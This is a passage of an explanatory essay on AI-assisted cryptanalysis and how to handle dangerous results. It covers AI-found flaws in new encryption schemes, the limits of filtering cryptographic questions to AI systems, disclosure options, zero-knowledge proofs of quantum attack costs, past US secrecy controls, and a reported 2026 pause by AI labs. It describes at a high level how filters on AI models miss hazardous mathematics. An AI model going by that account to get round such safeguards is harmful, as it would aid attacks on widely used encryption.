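Olejnik, in *AI grinding*, disagrees with Cook about creativity. He has found that AI makes it easy to come up with ideas for attacks, and that the hard part is discarding the bad ones. In August he examined a newly published scheme for computing on encrypted data and found a serious flaw the same day. The scheme hides its secret behind random errors, but for some of the error patterns its designers allowed, a later step removes the errors entirely. This is like adding only multiples of 5 to a number and then keeping only its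 remainder on division by 5. The result is exact, and in the usual case anyone can then calculate the secret key from the public one.

Another scheme that he and the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki studied lets a user commit to a hidden message and reveal it later. Its checking rule allowed a multiplier to be zero, which reduced the check to 0 = 0, so the same commitment could open to any message. Trying zero takes thoroughness more than creativity. Recent research papers have had far less scrutiny than RSA, so these examples are weak evidence about how easily AI could attack deployed ciphers. But they suggest that a confined system could find some attacks by systematic search, because a formal checker is very good at rejecting wrong ideas, which Olejnik finds hard.

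### Why a ban on cryptographic questions would not be enough

If the holder's choice of question matters so much, the obvious safeguard is for the system to refuse questions about cryptography. General models already have restrictions like this. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI said they were strengthening safeguards to prevent both their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

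A mathematics-only AI could not enforce such a rule itself, because it has no information about what cryptography is. Adding that information would weaken the confinement that was supposed to make it safe. People would have to enforce the rule, or a separate general model would have to do so by reading every question and result.

The reader would then have to draw a line between hazardous and harmless mathematics, and mathematics has no such line. A factoring algorithm is plain number theory, and so are many of the facts behind it. In the RSA example with N = 33, Alice's secret number 20 counts the whole numbers up to 33 that share no factor with 33 except 1. Euler studied such counts in the 1760s. Anyone who knows 33 and 20 can work out that the two primes add up to 33 − 20 + 1 = 14 and must therefore be 3 and 11. A ban on everything that bears on factoring would remove much of a first course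 in number theory, while a narrower ban would still allow hazardous mathematics.

A filter's mistakes would also create a lot of work when hazardous results are rare. Suppose again that one result in 5,000 is hazardous, and that a filter catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 results, it would flag about 500 harmless ones and, on average, 1.8 of the two hazardous ones. Experts would have to study every flagged result to find the hazardous ones, and the Möbius Bridge took two researchers nearly a month to check even though they knew what it was meant to do.

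Some uses of a result cannot be foreseen when it appears. In 1997 even an expert could not have flagged Kani's theorem as a threat to SIKE. A filter can compare a result only with the ciphers and attacks known at the time, not with a cipher designed 14 years later or an attack that combines the result with a theorem not yet proved. Reviewing old results whenever a new scheme appears would help, but by then the results may already be in print.

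A ban on cryptographic questions would still stop a user who knows the name of a cipher but not the mathematics behind it. It would also work fairly well for symmetric ciphers such as AES, because the tables and rounds in their designs are recognisable and mathematicians seldom study them outside cryptography. But public-key schemes rely on problems about whole numbers, curves and grids that mathematicians study for their own sake. The ban would therefore be least effective for these schemes, whose mathematical structure also leaves them most exposed to a new discovery.

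## Publishing, withholding and controlling dangerous results

No filter will catch every dangerous result, and some people look for such results on purpose. Someone will eventually have one and must decide whom to tell and how much to reveal.

### The finder's choices

Companies and governments have already tried most of the options for handling dangerous results. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about its attack a month before publishing it, and showed its lattice papers to officials and outside cryptographers two weeks before releasing them. The December announcements revealed very little beyond the existence of weaknesses. Google proved that it had an improved attack without revealing the attack itself. GCHQ kept its invention of public-key encryption secret.

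| Choice | What defenders get | What rivals get |
|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | The full method, so they can judge the danger and test replacements | A working attack before anyone has replaced the scheme |
| Warn those affected, then publish | Time to act before the method spreads | The method in the end, or sooner if somebody leaks it |
| Announce only that a weakness exists | A reason to migrate, but no way to judge how urgent it is | A reason to search, and often a hint about where |
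| Prove possession but hide the method | A reliable figure for part of the attack's cost | A more precise hint |
| Keep it secret | Nothing | Nothing, unless they steal or rediscover it |

Most researchers who find a software flaw warn the supplier first and publish after an embargo. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) describes this as a compromise between people who want no disclosure and people who want full disclosure. Embargoes usually last a few months, because a supplier can write a patch in that time. A patch can't fix a mathematical weakness in a cryptographic scheme, so users have to replace the scheme, which takes years.

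HAWK suited the software model because nobody had deployed it and its designers could withdraw it. For a scheme in wide use, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that people who find an attack should publish the resources it would need and withhold the method. People who overestimate those resources may put off migrating. The paper adds that Scott Aaronson has recently argued both for total non-disclosure and for full transparency. However, the paper sets no date for releasing the method, and an embargo with no end date is hard to tell apart from secrecy.

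Announcing that a weakness exists is worthwhile if it speeds up migration by more than it speeds up rivals. Suppose migration would take 60 months and rivals would find the attack in 12. They would then have 48 months to use it. If an announcement cut those figures to 36 and 6, they would have 30 months. But if it sped up only the rivals, they would have 54.

### Proof without disclosure

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. In the key exchange described earlier, Alice published 8, the remainder of 5^6 on division by 23. She can show Bob that she knows the exponent, 6, without telling him what it is. She picks a second exponent at random, say 3, and sends him 10, the remainder of 5^3. Bob tosses a coin. On heads he asks for the random exponent and checks that it gives 10. On tails he asks for the sum of the two exponents, 9, and checks that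 5^9 leaves the same remainder as 10 × 8, which is 11. (The powers of 5 repeat every 22 steps, so she subtracts 22 from any sum of 22 or more.) Bob can't learn anything about the 6 from either answer alone, because the random exponent disguises it. Someone who didn't know the exponent could prepare for one question but not both, so she would fail half the time. Her chance of passing 20 rounds, each with a new random exponent, is about one in a million.

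In March 2026, Google used a zero-knowledge proof for an estimate of the resources needed to attack elliptic curves with a quantum computer, but the proof covers only part of the attack. Babbush and Neven announced two designs for breaking a 256-bit curve with Shor's algorithm. One needs fewer than 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine the running time. The other needs fewer than 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. They estimated that either would run in minutes on fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, about a twentieth of the earlier figure.

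The proof covers one step of the attack, adding two points on the curve that bitcoin uses, which the attack repeats about 30 times. Google used SP1, a tool from the company Succinct Labs, which can prove that a known program ran correctly on a secret input. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives the example of a program that adds two secret numbers and outputs 5. Anyone can check a proof of that result without learning whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4. Google's secret input was its circuit, the list of operations for adding two points. The program ran the circuit on 9,024 test inputs and counted its qubits and gates.

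The program derived the test inputs from the circuit itself, so Google could not choose easy ones. A circuit that was wrong 1% of the time would pass all the tests with a probability of about 10^−39. One that was wrong 0.1% of the time would pass about once in 8,000 attempts, so somebody who tried thousands of slightly different circuits could find one that passed. The proof therefore shows that the circuit works on nearly all inputs, which is enough for Shor's algorithm. It does not cover the number of physical qubits or the running time, which depend on assumptions about hardware.

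On 17 April Trail of Bits published a forged proof that appeared to beat Google's, for a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. The forgery exploited two bugs in Google's checking program. One let a circuit perform operations that the program didn't count, and the other let it erase a qubit, which these circuits are not allowed to do. Google fixed the program, and its scientific claims still stand. The proof system worked as designed, because the flawed program really had run and produced those numbers. As with Lean, somebody has to check that the formal statement means what people think it means.

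A laboratory with a practical break could prove it more easily than with a zero-knowledge proof. It could publish the factors of a 2,048-bit number chosen by someone else, and anyone could check them by multiplying. Anthropic and OpenAI have offered neither kind of proof for the weaknesses they reported in December. A zero-knowledge proof would answer the sceptics, but the companies would have to state which problem had become easier and by how much, and they are withholding that information.

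### Two months of secrecy

Google's method stayed hidden for two months. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) recounts that he found the improvement at Google a year earlier and met objections when he wanted to publish it. The zero-knowledge proof was a compromise. In early June, André Schrottenloher, a researcher at the French institute Inria, published his own circuits in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026).

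| Circuit for one point addition | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Google, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewest gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |

Schrottenloher had combined ideas from papers that Google's researchers had already published. One of them, on a different quantum algorithm, showed how to multiply numbers using fewer qubits, and multiplication is also the most resource-intensive part of adding points. Gidney concludes that keeping one result secret means keeping related results secret too. A laboratory that wanted to hide a new attack might also have to withhold a good deal of harmless mathematics.

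He gives three more reasons against such proofs. Announcing a hidden solution attracts people to the problem, and in a field as small as quantum computing, it could increase the number working on it a hundredfold. Knowing that a solution exists is sometimes most of what a researcher needs. Criminals and spies also learn from the announcement whom to threaten. He concludes, "We should just publish openly".

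Other groups kept working on the problem in public. In July, *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (2026) reduced the number of logical qubits to 835, although its formula implies about two billion Toffoli gates. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) cites ECDSA.Fail, an open project that uses automated research to improve the same circuits.

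Two months may understate how long a secret of this kind can last. Schrottenloher was already an expert on the problem, and the main ideas had been published. Disclosure also posed little immediate danger, because no existing quantum computer can run the circuits. Gidney's advice is much less convincing for an attack that works on ordinary computers, because criminals could use it as soon as it was published.

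### Earlier attempts at control

American officials tried to control public research on cryptography almost as soon as it began. In 1977 an NSA employee warned the IEEE, an engineering society, that conference talks by Martin Hellman and other Stanford researchers might break export law. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) records that the IEEE went ahead with the talks. Faculty advisers presented some students' papers to make sure the universities would defend the presenters in court. The government took no action, and the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, denied that the agency had tried to suppress the work.

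That October the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later the Patent Office sent him a secrecy order under a 1951 law, making it a crime to disclose the invention. The university protested, and in June Higher Education Daily's *Universities, Researches Make Little from Patented Inventions* (1978) reported that officials had lifted the order. It lasted about two months and made Davida's device far better known. That year Inman also requested a secrecy order on a voice scrambler. He had decided to "err on the side of national security", according to an NSA history quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021). The scrambler's inventor fought the order too, and officials withdrew it within months.

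The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy 2014* counts 5,520 secrecy orders in force in September 2014, including 97 that were new that year. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (2026), a law student's note, questions whether the Constitution allows such orders on private inventors. They would be little use against a dangerous theorem anyway, because they apply to patent applications and nobody can patent a theorem.

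Inman then tried persuasion. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education agreed on a voluntary system in which researchers would send cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, which the researchers could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. The system gave the NSA an early look at the work of people willing to cooperate, but no power over anyone else. In 1989 Xerox agreed, at the NSA's request, not to publish a paper by Ralph Merkle on new ciphers. An outside reviewer gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

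The House Committee on Government Operations (1980) examined patent secrecy, public cryptography and nuclear data in one report, but American law treats nuclear data far more strictly than the other two. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is restricted from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen using public sources. In March 1979 the government used the act to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from printing an article by Howard Morland about how hydrogen bombs work. Morland had no security clearance and had relied on published material and interviews. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter from another amateur containing much the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article in November. Even this strict law had kept the information out of print for only about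 six months, and no higher court ruled on whether the ban was constitutional.

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program, but the State Department told him he needed an arms exporter's licence. He sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment, and in 1999 a panel of appeal judges agreed that the licensing system unlawfully restrained it. The full appeals court withdrew the panel's decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its export rules before the rehearing. Bernstein got to publish, and encryption software spread freely, but the case is a weaker precedent than people often assume because the panel's decision was withdrawn.

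In each of these cases the government faced a person who wanted to publish. An AI company may not want to publish, since it can have commercial reasons to stay on good terms with officials. In addition, no court has settled whether a model's output counts as anybody's speech.

### The pause of 2026

Anthropic stopped its AI work on cryptanalysis in October 2026 and Google stopped its own in November, according to a Reuters report in Geo News. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solution might break cryptography (The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*). The reason was that a major breakthrough could "melt the internet", according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption*.

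Two anonymous sources told Reuters that all three companies had paused at the NSA's request. VandeHei, writing the same day, was less sure that all of them had. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds, citing the New York Times, that the agency wanted any remaining work confined to a small team in close contact with it.

The NSA is now considering more permanent rules. Reuters' sources described three possible ones. People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work, companies would have to limit the ability of their customers' models to find weaknesses, and the NSA would see any significant finding first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be legal requirements, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply. A clearance requirement would be the most stringent American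 restriction on cryptography since the export controls of the 1990s.

Requiring clearances would cause immediate problems because the companies employ many foreign researchers. One source said some non-American cryptographers could have their own work classified and lose the right to read it. Limiting customers' access to models would also affect researchers outside the companies. Saarinen used two commercial models to show that a claimed attack on HAWK failed, and safeguards have already kept GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 out of the codebreaking benchmark.

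OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that "who sees what when" was a decision for government officials. According to VandeHei, the NSA already examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows their release. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime". Companies under such review may comply with requests whose legality no court has tested.

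### Whether to keep looking

The best reason for a pause is that nobody, in China or elsewhere, can steal an attack that a laboratory has not developed. The NSA, for example, kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret, reportedly for more than five years, and used it for spying. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw and released it in April 2017. A month later the WannaCry program used the same flaw to disable hundreds of thousands of computers, including many in British hospitals, even though Microsoft had issued a patch in March. A stolen attack on elliptic curves would be worse because there would be no patch for it.

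Supporters of restraint can also argue that the longer nobody has a working attack, the more time people have to replace vulnerable keys. Mowshowitz thinks a pause at the three leading companies would gain between a few months and a year or two, and that this is worth having if the consequences of a break are bad enough. He rejects the slogan that governments cannot ban mathematics, because in practice they can mostly stop this kind of research at a few large companies.

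However, he also says the pause makes it harder to persuade people to prepare, because nobody will know in advance what will break or when. Meanwhile, the companies continue to train better models for other purposes. When one of them resumes the work, or a thief steals a model and uses it, several schemes might be broken in quick succession. He thinks only slowing AI development as a whole would prevent that.

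Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who helped invent zero-knowledge proofs in the 1980s, supports careful disclosure and closer coordination with security agencies, but not slower research (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). She argues that discoveries will not stay within one country or a handful of laboratories, and that people trust ciphers because experts have tried hard to break them. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in confidence in the field, but cryptographers without such an interest commonly make the same argument. Anthropic and OpenAI, which both want to resume the work, cited her in their joint statement and said that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

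Christopher Soghoian told Reuters, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math", and predicted that foreign companies would do whatever research Americans could not. He also objects to the NSA's role, because the agency both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes his complaint that outsiders never know "whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". This objection is strongest against the proposal for a first look, because an agency that learned of a new weakness before anyone else would have a reason to use it before warning those at risk, as the NSA did with the Windows flaw. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that large companies and independent experts say research controls would harm national security.

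The pause also stops the reports that CIRG requested on failed attacks and the effort behind them. Suppose experts think there is a 20% chance that a scheme has a weakness within reach of today's models. If a search that would find such a weakness 70% of the time finds nothing, the chance falls to about 7%. If the search was so brief that it would succeed only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to about 18%. Defenders choosing a replacement for elliptic curves therefore need to know how thorough the search was.

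Reports of failure would also save rivals some effort by showing them where not to look, but that is a minor drawback when millions of people are about to adopt the schemes. The best time to find a flaw in a new scheme is before anyone relies on it, as happened with HAWK, so a pause that covered the post-quantum candidates would do more harm than one limited to RSA and elliptic curves. The companies have not said which schemes their pause covers. Altman pointed out that work on new schemes is hard to separate from work on older ones, because the attacks that designers look for when testing a new scheme may also work on older schemes.

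### How far behind the others are

The estimates given earlier of how far Chinese developers are behind were 90 days, six to nine months and about 12 months, none with a stated method. The weaknesses reported in December were found with American models that were not yet public, so comparing only released models may understate the American lead, though Chinese companies presumably have unreleased models too.

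Any such countdown starts when the American companies made their discoveries, and they are keeping the exact dates secret. VandeHei traces the private talks to the summer, and Anthropic's pause began in October. If August and October are taken as two possible starting points, the estimates give these dates for a rival's discovery:

| Estimated gap | Discovery in August 2026 | Discovery in October 2026 |
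|---|---|---|
| 90 days | November 2026 | January 2027 |
| 6 to 9 months | February to May 2027 | April to July 2027 |
| 12 months | August 2027 | October 2027 |

A rival may already have the result by the shortest estimate, and even by the longest would have it years before Google and the US federal agencies are due to finish migrating. Pausing American research would change these dates only by leaving less for a rival to steal.

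Whether the pause is worthwhile therefore depends partly on the length of the gap. Stealing an attack saves rivals, at most, the time they would have needed to find it themselves. If the chance of theft is 20%, continuing the research gives rivals an average of about 18 extra days with the attack when the gap is three months, and about 73 when it is 12 months. Defenders lose most from a pause when the gap is short, because rivals will soon find whatever the American companies would have warned about. The companies should probably resume looking for weaknesses soon if the 90-day estimate is right, but the case for waiting while they improve their security is stronger if the gap is a year or more.

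The small team that the NSA reportedly asked for would be a compromise between the two. A few people working on isolated computers could keep looking for weaknesses with less risk of theft. But if every member needed an American clearance, the team would exclude many of the cryptographers best able to judge its findings, and the public would depend on the NSA to pass on its warnings.
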